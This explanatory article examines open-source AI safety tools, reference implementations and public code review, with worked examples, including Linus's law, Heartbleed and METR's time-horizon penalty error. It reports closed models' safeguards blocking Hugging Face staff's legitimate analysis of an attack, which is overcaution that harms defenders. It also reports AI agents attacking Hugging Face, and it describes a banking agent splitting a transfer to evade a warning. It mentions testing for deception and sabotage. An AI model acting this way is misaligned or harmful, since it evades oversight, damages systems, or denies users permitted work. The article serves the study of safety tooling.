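# Open-source AI safety tools: public review, trust and the risks of reference implementations

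## What open development and reference implementations are

AI safety tools are programs that test, filter, monitor or audit AI systems. They include test suites that measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, filters that block dangerous requests, and libraries that compare a lending model's error rates for men and women. AI companies, government institutes, universities and volunteers write these programs, and many publish the code. Some published code is also a reference implementation, which means it shows how a test or a technical standard should work, and other people copy it or compare their own versions with it.

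### Four meanings of "open"

Whether a program is open source depends on its licence. *The Open Source Definition* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) sets ten criteria for a program's distribution terms, and access to the code is only one of them. The licence must also let anyone change the program and pass on the changed version, and it may not exclude any person or field of use. Test code that a company publishes "for academic research only" is therefore not open source.

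Open development concerns how people build software. OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, treats it as a separate commitment in its statement of principles, *The Four Opens*. The project commits to keeping its repository (the store of files and their history of changes) public throughout development, reviewing code in public and publishing its roadmap. An open-source licence requires none of this, so a company can write a tool in private for a year and then put the finished code online. The OpenInfra Foundation's *The Four Opens* argues for open development on the grounds that users should be able to influence the software's future direction.

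Code can serve as a reference implementation without being openly developed. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published its small *simple-evals* library under an open-source licence so that outsiders could see how it arrived at the accuracy figures it announces with new models. But OpenAI warns that it does not monitor issues (public reports of problems) or pull requests (changes that outsiders propose). It accepts no new tests, though it might accept bug fixes. In July 2025 it stopped updating the library for new models, but the repository still hosts the reference implementations of three benchmarks: HealthBench (medical conversations), BrowseComp (web research) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

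Open governance concerns who makes decisions about a project. OpenStack's contributors elect their team leads and the members of a technical committee. According to Fairlearn's *About Us* page, Miro Dudik of Microsoft Research started this fairness toolkit in 2018 as code to accompany a research paper, and the project adopted neutral governance in 2021. It now lists by name nine maintainers, who have the right to accept changes and publish new versions. Petri, a toolbox for testing models for deception and similar tendencies, came from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Its code had been open since October 2025, but Anthropic controlled its development until 2026, when it handed that role to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people across the industry would regard the results as neutral.

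Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a company that releases them, making them "open weights", lets others run the model on their own machines. The Open Source Initiative wrote a separate definition for AI, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, because AI systems combine software with data and weights. It has since complained, in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, that many people say "Open Source AI" when they mean only open weights. Whether companies should release weights is a separate dispute, because a safety tool can be open or closed whether or not the model it is used on is open. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples in which the tool and the model differ. PAPILLON is an open tool that strips private data from queries before they go to a closed model, while the French company Mistral sells access to a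 closed moderation service that developers can use with an open model.

### What safety tools do

An evaluation is a repeatable test of an AI system, made up of tasks, a procedure for running them and a scoring rule. An **evaluation framework** is software that runs such tests. One current example is *Inspect*, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released to the public in May 2024. An Inspect evaluation has three parts. The dataset is usually a table with prompts in one column and the right answers, or guidance for grading, in the other. The solver sends each prompt to the model and collects the reply, and the scorer decides whether the reply passes. The institute's introductory example uses short stories in which people move objects between rooms, each followed by a question about where an object was or where someone will look for it. In this example, the solver prompts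 the model to reason step by step and then to criticise its own answer. The replies are free text, so the scorer uses a language model to grade them.

**Collections of evaluations** hold the tests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* gathers community-written versions of published benchmarks, including tests of hacking skill, stereotyping and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its rules). It held more than 70 evaluations after eight months, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025). In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, the institute's JJ Allaire wrote that he launched the shared collection because organisations had kept their own versions of the same benchmarks, which meant duplicated work and a lack of peer review. Because the collection is separate from the framework that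 runs it, a bug in one evaluation distorts only that evaluation's score, whereas a bug in the framework can affect every test that runs on it.

**Vulnerability scanners** run a set of prepared attacks on a model and record which ones succeed. NVIDIA's *garak* is an open-source scanner that the company updates with outside contributors. According to Help Net Security's *Garak* (2025), it checks for jailbreaks, toxic output, invented facts and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. It works with most models that programs can access over the web.

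**Guardrails** are filters or classifiers that check an AI system's inputs or outputs while people are using it. François and colleagues point out that most closed models come with some filtering built in, so developers who build on open models have more of this work to do. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is one open tool for this, and its documentation uses garak for vulnerability scanning, according to the research firm Sacra in *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier*. Because guardrails act on live traffic, a broken one lets a harmful answer through or blocks a harmless one, whereas a broken evaluation produces a wrong number.

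**Fairness and explanation toolkits** are used in ethical review and research. Fairlearn calculates how a model's results differ between groups and offers algorithms to reduce the differences. Its maintainers say nobody can fully "debias" a system or guarantee fairness. They also found that practitioners needed help measuring unfairness more often than they needed the original paper's method for correcting it. Explanation tools are meant to show what happens inside a model. François and colleagues cite Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal activity into features a person may be able to interpret.

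### Reference implementations

The standard definition comes from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its entry *Reference Implementation* describes an implementation of a standard that people can use as the definitive interpretation of that standard's requirements. Such code can prove that the standard can be implemented, help check the tools that test other products, and be used to test the compatibility of independent programs. NIST adds that a reference implementation "may or may not have the quality of a commercial product".

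AI evaluations rarely have a formal standard, only a research paper that leaves out some details. OpenAI notes in simple-evals that scores are sensitive to the wording of prompts, and that this wording varies a good deal across recent publications. A footnote to its results mentions a small change to the pattern that extracts the model's answer from its reply on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Few papers include such details, so in practice the code becomes the specification, and an error in it is hard to distinguish from a rule of the test.

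Three other kinds of software resemble reference implementations. Developers build a prototype to find out whether an idea works; they may throw it away, and nobody else has reason to treat its behaviour as correct. A production system serves real users and has to keep working when they behave badly or arrive in large numbers. A conformance test checks whether somebody else's program meets a specification. As NIST's *What is this thing called Conformance?* explains, testers try inputs and compare the outputs with expected results. A mismatch proves that the program does not conform, but finding none does not prove that it does, although a larger and more varied set of inputs justifies more confidence.

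A reference implementation has to follow its specification correctly, but it doesn't have to be fit for service. For example, a guardrail's developers might publish a demonstration server that receives a message, classifies it correctly and returns the verdict, which is enough for a reader to understand the method. The server may have no authentication, so that anyone who can reach it can use it or change its settings. It may lack input checks, so that an oversized or malformed message crashes it. If it handles one message at a time, heavy traffic will bring it down, and the application behind it must then either stop or carry on unfiltered. It may also come with no promise that anyone will fix security holes. These gaps are acceptable in a demonstration, but they become faults when someone uses the demonstration in a real service, as has happened with example servers for the Model Context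 Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

A reference implementation can also contain bugs. Abbas and colleagues, who maintain Inspect Evals, name "buggy reference implementations" among the obstacles that organisations cannot overcome alone.

### From repository to release decision

Open-source tools already inform decisions about real models. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it as a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. A hypothetical example shows where a fault can enter this process and who could notice it.

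A doctoral student writes an evaluation of 200 prompts. In each one, a stranger tries to get a shop's AI assistant to reveal a customer's address. Her scorer passes any reply that contains the words "I can't share". One model gives the address away in 30 replies, but in 20 of those it first says "I can't share". The scorer therefore counts only 10 leaks and reports a rate of 5%, when the true rate is 15%. This is a silent failure, because the program prints a plausible number and shows no error message. The student is the first person who could notice the mistake, if she reads the replies that passed as well as those that failed. She publishes the repository with her paper.

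A volunteer engineer wants to add the test to a shared collection. He makes a fork (his own copy of the collection's code), writes his version of the test there, and opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to add it. An older version of Fairlearn's *Contribution Guide* describes the same process, in which a pull request triggers automated tests and maintainers must review it promptly. The volunteer has a good chance of spotting the faulty rule because he works through it line by line while rewriting the scorer. But he also has a reason to leave it alone, since his task is to reproduce the published test.

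A fellow volunteer and a project manager review his work, if the collection follows the practice that Abbas and colleagues describe for the volunteer groups at Inspect Evals. There, one manager oversees five to ten engineers, who work in pairs and check each other's versions. Automated tests confirm that the code runs. Reviewers then run leading models on part of the data and investigate if the results differ from the reference implementation's by more than 5%. In the invented case, that comparison would miss the student's mistake, because a faithful copy repeats it and matches her figures. Reviewers are more likely to find the mistake by reading the logs, which record each prompt and reply. To save money, contributors often run only 10 to 20% of a dataset. With 20 of the 200 prompts, reviewers would on average see two wrongly passed replies. But Abbas and colleagues describe log reading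 as a way to find broken tools that lower scores and models that game the task, and a reviewer looking for those problems may miss a polite refusal.

A maintainer accepts the pull request and later publishes a release, a numbered version of the whole collection that anyone can install with one command. When publishing a release, the maintainer looks at dozens of changes together.

An engineer at the company that built the shop assistant installs the release. She may have found it in a public catalogue of AI tools, such as the one kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The catalogue's entry for *Inspect* carries a disclaimer that the OECD has not vetted or endorsed the tools. Her installation brings in dependencies, the outside code and data that the evaluation needs to run. These can change or disappear. Inspect Evals, for example, includes a warning that a dataset of 12,500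 competition mathematics problems has gone offline after a copyright complaint. Developers can guard against unexpected changes by recording exact versions in a lock file, as OpenAI does for the code in *Frontier Evals*. A missing dataset stops the program, so the engineer will notice it, but she gets no such warning about the scorer. She makes a private fork, connects it to the company's unreleased model, which leaks exactly as the student's did, and runs the test.

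An analyst turns the logs into a table for management. Abbas and colleagues advise against relying on a bare average, so he reports the 5% leak rate with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8%. The true rate, 15%, is well outside that interval. The interval accounts for random variation in which 200 prompts were chosen, but not for a scorer that marks wrong answers as right. He could still open the logs and read 20 replies to check the scoring.

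The head of product has set a limit of 10% and approves the release. She sees one row of a table, and has grounds to question the number in it only if it conflicts with something else she knows, such as complaints from a customer trial.

Some weeks later, a stranger who uses the same evaluation reads his logs, finds the replies that the scorer wrongly passed, and opens an issue. The maintainer corrects the scorer and publishes a new release. The company's private fork still contains the old scorer and will keep reporting 5% until the engineer learns of the correction and copies it over.

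## The case for publishing safety tools, and its critics

The stranger in that example could find and report the faulty scorer because the student had published it. Advocates of open safety tools often start from cases like this, in which an outsider notices what the author missed. They also cite cost, local differences in what counts as harm, and the danger of depending on one supplier. Several of these advocates stand to gain from openness themselves. There is also a conflict between wanting comparable results and wanting to define harm locally.

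### The Columbia Convening

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held a meeting in San Francisco on 19 November 2024 that covered many of these arguments. According to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, twelve experts first spent six weeks on a 40-page background paper. More than 45 people from universities, non-profits and companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Mistral then discussed the subject in five tracks. The organisers wanted to influence the AI Action Summit that France hosted in February 2025, and the French minister for AI gave the closing remarks.

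In the proceedings, François and colleagues conclude that openness can make AI safer because it allows independent scrutiny, lets many parties build their own protections and involves more cultures in oversight. The meeting collected practitioners' judgements and did not test this conclusion experimentally. Its organisers, Mozilla and Columbia, had already publicly supported openness in 2023, when they coordinated an open letter with more than 1,800 signatories that called it "an antidote not a poison".

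The proceedings are more useful for their list of what was missing. For each of five kinds of risk, participants listed the tools they knew of and the gaps they saw.

| Risk | Tools that participants listed | Gaps that they found |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Hash matching, which recognises copies of known images | No open benchmark for child safety; hash matching misses new and AI-generated images |
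| Other harmful content | Input and output filters; many benchmarks | Filters mostly handle English text in chatbots; benchmarks follow no common standard, and most send a single message |
| Bias | Sets of test sentences; two evaluation tools | Nothing listed for retraining, filtering or monitoring |
| Leaks of personal data | Programs that find and remove names, card numbers and similar details | A lack of benchmarks for comparing models |
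| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Detectors; collections of attacks | Few test sets in other languages; most defences built in during training were research code |

An empty place in the list means that nobody at the meeting named a tool, though one may have existed. Participants also worried about agents, AI systems that take actions such as booking travel or moving money. A guardrail that checks one action at a time can miss harm that comes from several actions combined. François and colleagues describe a banking agent that avoids a warning on a $30,000 transfer by scheduling three transfers of $9,999 at 3 a.m.

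### Reading the method and rerunning the test

Suppose a company announces that its model refuses 98% of harmful requests. The figure depends on which requests the company sent and what its scorer counted as a refusal. If the company publishes the requests and the scorer, outsiders can see how it got the figure and dispute its choices.

François and colleagues make a similar point about filters. Some closed services return a verdict on each message but not the probability behind it, so a tester can measure the filter's performance only at the threshold the supplier chose. With the probabilities, she could measure how much harmful text the filter catches and how much harmless text it blocks by mistake at any threshold. But a supplier could return probabilities without publishing any code, so this example supports disclosure more than it supports open source.

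The argument from inspection holds only if the published code produced the reported figure and someone competent reads it. The next section covers the evidence on whether outsiders read such code and what they find. Even careful reading of the code reveals only the method. To judge a particular result, a reader also needs the exact model version, the settings and the model's replies, all of which a company can keep private while publishing its code.

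Rerunning the test is a better check because the outsider no longer has to take the company's word for what happened. The outsider needs access to the same model and data, and enough money to send all the prompts. Access is often the obstacle, since a company decides whether to release a model before outsiders can use it. A rerun also repeats any mistake in the test, just as the volunteer's faithful copy repeated the student's mistake. Matching results make careless execution and selective reporting less likely, but they are not evidence that the scoring rule is right.

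### Sharing the work

Governments and researchers can also avoid duplicating work by publishing their test software. The UK AI Safety Institute's (now the AI Security Institute) *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) presents Inspect as a way to make the approach to evaluations consistent around the world. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped that other institutes, research organisations and academics would adapt the software and build on it. The institute had no product to sell, although the minister responsible used the release to claim that Britain led the world in AI safety.

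Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, had more to lose from sharing because it had already run tens of thousands of samples through its own framework. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the organisation abandoned that framework after a three-month trial. Every evaluator needs sandboxes, sealed-off environments where an agent can run code without doing damage, and Apollo thought it wasteful for each to build its own. It had also found it painful to convert its tests into its partners' frameworks. It hoped that Inspect would become a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it.

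Apollo acknowledged several drawbacks to adopting Inspect. It gave up control over design, including the priority its own framework had put on type safety, which means automatic checks that each piece of data has the expected form. General-purpose software is also more complicated than software written for one team. New features depend on somebody else's priorities, and moving the old tests could take weeks and introduce bugs. The team behind Inspect seems to have outweighed these drawbacks by often answering hard questions within hours and building many requested features by the next morning. That advantage depended on a few people at one institute, and Apollo might have rejected a project with the same licence but slower maintainers. Apollo also has an interest in persuading others to adopt Inspect, since it expects to benefit more from its own investment if they do.

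Publishing a safety tool does not by itself stop others from building similar ones. François and colleagues report that the open tools they surveyed had multiplied, overlapped and often failed to work together. Somebody has to persuade people to use the same framework, and even then their results may not be comparable. Two teams can run the same Inspect evaluation with different prompts, numbers of attempts or grader models, and a reader who sees only the final scores will not know about these differences.

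### Tools for organisations that cannot build their own

Large AI companies can pay engineers to write filters and tests. Yacine Jernite argues in *ROOST* that small developers often cannot, that ready-made products may not suit them, and that suppliers sometimes refuse them access. Jernite works at Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models and data, so its customers are among those who would benefit from published safety tools.

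ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that builds and maintains free safety software. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, puts its initial funding at $27 million, from backers including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. These companies have interests of their own. Roblox, a games platform popular with young children, has struggled with child safety for years, according to Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group*. ROOST's *Meet Our Team* also lists Camille François, the lead author of the Columbia meeting's proceedings, as its founding president.

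ROOST's main example is Coop, a program that moderators use to review reported content and act on it. Coop handles what users post, whether or not an AI system made it, and can pass material to other organisations' automatic detectors. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), a start-up had sold the software as a hosted service called Cove. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 and spent several months rebuilding it, because no outside organisation could have run the original on its own machines. Simply putting the original code online would therefore have been of little use to a small organisation. ROOST released a first version in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June.

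ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes one such organisation, a messaging platform with a small team. Kyodo pays $260 a month to run Coop, which ROOST says is 60% less than the alternatives. In two weeks, Kyodo found 19 threats to child safety that it would otherwise have missed. Another, unnamed organisation told ROOST that it had cut its safety team's costs by about 95%. A supplier chose to publish these figures about satisfied users. The count of threats found also leaves out how many the tool missed and how many harmless users it flagged.

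Khan worries most that the smallest organisations will still be left out because they lack the people to install and adapt free software. She suggests that ROOST offer them training, grants or technical help. She is broadly sympathetic to the project. Her article carries a note that the Knight Foundation, which supports ROOST, has also given grants to the magazine that published it.

### Who defines harm

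A filter needs a definition of what to block, and a definition that suits one place may be wrong in another. François and colleagues point out that the harm people will accept from an AI system differs between schools and hospitals. Participants at the Columbia meeting complained that existing filters and datasets were often centred on the West. If people can change a tool, they can add their own languages and rules.

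OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes open-weight safety classifiers that let developers write their own policy in ordinary language. The model reads the policy together with each message and decides whether the message breaks it. An older kind of classifier learns one definition of harm during training, so changing the definition means retraining it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a forum for people recovering from eating disorders could forbid talk of calorie targets, while a cookery site using the same model could allow it.

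But the developer writes the policy, and the people it affects may never see it. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and try it with their own policy, but the download doesn't show which policy a particular platform uses, who wrote it or what it replaced. Khan notes that ROOST, too, provides no universal guidelines for moderation, so each platform has to write its own. Jernite argues that developers left to balance competing interests by themselves tend to neglect marginalised groups, and that they should expose their choices to outside criticism. A company could adopt every tool ROOST offers and still not open its choices to that criticism.

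The freedom to adapt a test also lets a company embarrassed by its failure rate loosen the definition of failure, since the licence permits looser definitions as well as stricter ones. Even honest changes can defeat the purpose of sharing the test, which was to compare results. If two communities define harassment differently, their pass rates are not comparable, even if both report 90%. One way to address this is to run a fixed public version for comparison and a local version for decisions, and to report both results.

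### Keeping control when a supplier changes course

A company that rents a filter over the internet has to accept the supplier's decisions, such as changing thresholds, raising prices or closing the service. François and colleagues argue that developers who control their own safety tools are better protected against unexpected updates. Coop's users, for example, could keep running and changing their copies if ROOST shut down.

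This argument is central to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip maker NVIDIA launched in July 2026 to develop open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* counted 27 founding members, including Microsoft and Dell. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* relies on an incident from the same month, in which AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff asked closed commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. The staff then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines, to go through more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, and contained the intrusion.

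The incident shows that a supplier's rules can stop a legitimate user at the worst moment. However, it was an open-weight model that helped Hugging Face, while the Alliance argues for both open weights and open safety tools. Its best-known critic, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, objects only to the open weights. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that he stayed out of the Alliance because he feared that people would turn open-weight models into weapons, and that he wanted compulsory safety testing for all AI models. Someone could share that fear and still want the safety tests to be open.

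NVIDIA gains commercially when organisations stop renting closed models and run their own, because it sells the processors they use. Many other members of the Alliance sell security products. The Alliance also has a political aim, since in its statement NVIDIA asks regulators to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". On 2 September 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over the Alliance and promised "neutral governance". This reduces NVIDIA's control over the group but does not change the members' shared interest.

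Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* also claims that portable defences stay effective when an organisation changes its models or suppliers. Somebody would have to test this for each tool, because a filter tuned to one model may miss harmful replies from another. Keeping a private copy gives users control, but they then have to find and apply every repair themselves, like the company in the shop-assistant example.

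### From "can be inspected" to "can be trusted"

Each of these arguments supports letting people read, rerun, change or keep a program, but whether anyone can then rely on the program is a separate question. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) distinguishes three things people mean by openness: properties of a release, such as its licence; actions it makes possible, such as modifying the system; and effects people hope for, such as transparency or autonomy. A release can have the right properties without making the actions possible, as when a licence lets anyone modify a model but hardly anyone can afford the computing power to do it. People may also take the actions without achieving the effects they hoped for.

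Paris and Rismani borrow their approach from system safety, a branch of engineering used in the aerospace and car industries. System safety engineers treat accidents as failures of a whole system, which can happen even when every component works. For example, a car with sound brakes and self-driving software that runs without errors will still crash if the software brakes too late.

They apply this to an invented organisation that releases a language model for a minority dialect, with its weights, code and training data, so that speakers can adapt it. Even with the most generous licence possible, the plan can fail. The speakers may lack money or training, or may not know that "open source" means they are allowed to change the model. The law may restrict what they can do with their own digital infrastructure. Another organisation may own the training data and stop sharing new versions. Local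 institutions may adapt the model once but be unable to maintain it without the original developers. The paper is a conceptual argument about AI systems with one fictional case, so it cannot show how often openness fails or whether safety tools fail in the same ways. But its method can also be applied to safety tools, and it suggests at least three points at which being able to inspect a tool may not lead to trust in it.

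A company can publish a filter and then run an older release, a modified copy or the same code with a laxer threshold. Someone who downloads a release can compare its digital fingerprint with the one the maintainers published, but people using a chatbot over the internet have no such way to check what the company's servers are running.

A correctly installed test may also measure the wrong thing. François and colleagues cite research by Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit, into the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. The research found that many of the listed tools used faulty or discredited methods to assess qualities such as fairness and explainability, even though anyone could read the catalogue.

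Finally, the person who finds a fault may have no power to do anything about it. The stranger who reported the student's scoring rule got it corrected, but neither he nor the maintainer could make the company reconsider its release. Paris and Rismani therefore want anyone assessing openness to look at who controls a system and whether there are working channels for reporting errors. For a safety tool, an assessor would ask who has to answer a report, how quickly, and whether a confirmed fault reopens decisions based on the old results.

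### Reasons to keep a tool closed

A company that buys a closed filter can settle some of those questions by contract, requiring the supplier to repair faults within a fixed time, keep the service running and give warning of changes. Users of free software often have no such promise. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the software without warranty and limits its contributors' liability for damage. Kyodo's team relied on ROOST's developer community to solve problems with Coop, and ROOST describes that help as critical. Volunteers can be quick and expert, but they can stop helping at any time. An organisation without engineers may be safer with a hosted service that someone else maintains than with an open program that nobody on its staff understands.

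Liability also gives the supplier of a paid filter a financial reason to be careful, because if the filter fails and people come to harm, the buyer may have a claim against an identifiable company. The strength of that reason depends on the contract, which may limit the supplier's liability to a sum far below the damage. Neither support nor liability strictly requires secret code, because the Apache licence allows anyone who passes the software on to sell support or a warranty in their own name. A better argument for keeping the code secret is that somebody must be paid to take responsibility, and suppliers find it easier to charge for a product that competitors cannot copy.

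Some material cannot safely be public. Test questions lose their value once models have trained on them. Tools against child abuse also face a legal barrier. François and colleagues note that laws on possessing abuse images make it hard to share datasets, and that PhotoDNA, a widely known matching tool, requires Microsoft's permission. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) announced an OpenAI classifier that recognises previously uncatalogued abuse images, which addresses one of the gaps participants had identified in 2024. The classifier is free, but OpenAI gives it only to organisations that apply, win approval and can review and report what it finds. Even the Open Secure AI Alliance proposes an exchange that would collect reports of AI incidents and near misses confidentially and publish only the lessons, presumably because few companies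 would describe their failures in public.

A company can also let selected inspectors examine a closed tool. François and colleagues, who support openness, accept that auditors can trace how a closed model was built and give that information to the people who need it. The same could apply to a closed evaluation. An auditor could be allowed to see the deployed version, read the private logs and hold up a release, none of which a reader of a public repository can do. But everyone else must rely on the auditor's competence and independence, and they cannot repeat the work if they doubt the result.

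## How public code is reviewed and how often review finds faults

Publishing a safety tool lets outsiders look for faults, but it does not make anyone responsible for doing so. For public review to remove a fault from use, someone has to read or run the code, recognise the fault and report it. A maintainer then has to confirm the report and publish a fix, and users have to install it.

### From fault to installed fix

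Most people who use a library run it and look at the results without ever reading its code. Reading code and running it reveal different faults. In the shop-assistant example, the faulty rule was visible in the scorer's code but not in the leak rate it produced. Other faults show up only in use. Staff at METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, meet to read records of what the models did. In an interview in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, METR's David Rein says they have found faults such as a task that needed the internet in an environment that blocked it, or a file that had never reached the test machine.

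A fault is easy to recognise when the program crashes, but to recognise a silent failure the reader has to know what the right result would have been. This is harder with reference implementations because the code often contains decisions that the research paper left open. A reader who finds an odd rule in a scorer may reasonably assume that its developers intended it.

Someone who recognises a fault may correct their own copy without reporting it, because writing a report takes time and the reporter risks being wrong in public. Projects also need a private channel for security faults, since a public issue informs attackers too. At some projects, such as OpenAI's simple-evals, nobody monitors the reports.

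The maintainer then has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a fault or a deliberate choice, and write a fix that breaks nothing else. Correcting an evaluation's scorer also changes the scores, so the maintainer must either recalculate old results or accept that new ones are no longer comparable with them. A maintainer may put off a small correction for that reason.

Finally, users have to install the new version. A project with a lock file keeps using the faulty version until someone updates the file, and the owner of a private fork may never hear about the fix.

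Even if each of the five steps (looking, recognising, reporting, fixing and installing) usually succeeds, the whole sequence may not. For example, if each step had a hypothetical 80% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the chance of the fix reaching a particular user would be only about 33%.

### Linus's law

Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open source, was more optimistic in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. Raymond meant that if enough people test and develop a program, almost any problem will be easy for somebody to understand.

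A simple form of the law covers the looking and recognising steps. If n people examine the code independently, and each has a probability p of finding a particular fault, then the probability that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reviewer has a 2% chance of noticing a subtle fault, fifty reviewers would find it with a probability of about 64%. If fifty people download the tool but only five examine the code, the probability falls to about 10%. Reaching 95% would take about 149 reviewers. These numbers illustrate the formula and do not come from measurements of real projects. They show why a download count is poor evidence of review, because n counts only the people who examine the relevant lines.

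The formula also assumes that reviewers' chances of success are independent, which they rarely are. Reviewers of an AI evaluation may have taken the same courses, run the same automated checks and started from the same paper. Suppose that nobody in the group knows how to recognise half of all faults, and that each reviewer has a 4% chance of spotting any one of the others. The average chance per reviewer is still 2%, but fifty reviewers now have about a 43% chance of finding a given fault, and no number of similar reviewers can raise that above 50%. Adding one statistician or native speaker of the language under test might help more than fifty more engineers.

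A reviewer who believes that hundreds of others have already checked a popular library has less reason to check it carefully, so p may fall as n appears to rise.

### What happened in Linux and OpenSSL

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Linus's law on Linux itself in *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009). They used version-control logs to identify who had changed each file in the kernel, or core, of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, then compared these patterns with a list of the kernel's known security vulnerabilities. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to contain a vulnerability than files changed by fewer than nine.

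Linus's law concerns people who look for faults, whereas the study counted people who changed the code, so the finding does not refute the law. Every change can add a fault. Heavily edited files also tend to be large and complicated, and security researchers may examine them more closely and so find more of their vulnerabilities. Meneely and Williams found a correlation and could not show that extra developers caused the vulnerabilities. They also found more vulnerabilities in files where otherwise separate groups of developers had worked, which they counted in the law's favour. Still, a long list of contributors is weak evidence that a file is safe.

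Heartbleed is the best-known case of a serious fault that survived in public code. It was in OpenSSL, a library that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt traffic. To check that a connection was alive, one computer could send another a short message, state its length and ask for the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

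A contributor wrote the faulty code, another developer reviewed it, and it entered the public repository on 31 December 2011. OpenSSL released it in March 2012. The public learned of the fault just over two years later, in April 2014, after Neel Mehta of Google and a team at the Finnish security company Codenomicon had each found it. OpenSSL published the repair, a few lines that check the length, on the day of the announcement. But Durumeric and colleagues, who scanned the internet for *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), found that 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable almost two months after the announcement.

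Heartbleed went undetected for years even though the code was public, widely used and checked by a named reviewer. It is remembered because it was so severe, so it isn't good evidence of how often review misses faults. That rate also can't be calculated from a project's list of repaired faults, which omits the faults everyone missed. One way to estimate it is to plant known faults in a copy of the code and count how many the reviewers find, though planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

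### METR's penalty term

An error in one of the most closely watched measurements in AI shows how a fault can hide in statistics. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human expert. The analysis that METR published in March 2026 used about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. Each model tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

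p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. The number h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR looks for the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. In practice, this means maximising the sum

L = Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

over all the tasks, where S is the share of the model's attempts at a task that succeeded. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family. Each task in a family of nine similar ones therefore counts for a third as much as a task with no relatives.

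Until 3 March 2026, METR's code maximised something slightly different:

10 × L − β²

The extra term, −β², penalises steep curves. Statisticians often add this kind of penalty, called regularisation, to stop a curve from following random noise in a small dataset. But this one pulled the slope, β, towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that a model does equally well on one-second and one-day tasks. METR concedes there was no good reason to pull the slope in that direction.

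A curve that is too shallow does most harm when a model can already do nearly everything in the test. Few tasks are then long enough to show where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the curve's slope, β. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 2 × 4^(1/β) hours under METR's formula. That is 8 hours with β = 1, but about 9.3 hours with β = 0.9, which is 17% higher even though the model's performance is the same.

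METR found something similar with real data from Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time. In one experiment, METR edited the results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had improved.

Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, enough to turn 15 hours into 12. The penalty had tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which would have made progress look a little faster than it was. It had also lowered most 80% horizons, the task lengths at which METR predicts success four times out of five. METR left the term in its code but changed the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

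METR has not publicly credited anyone with finding the error. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records the correction in one line, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions it in passing. In The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, METR's founder Beth Barnes explains that the penalty made little difference while the tests had plenty of informative data, and distorted results only as models approached the limit of the task suite. She concluded that researchers should always plot their data. She does not mention anyone outside METR reporting the error.

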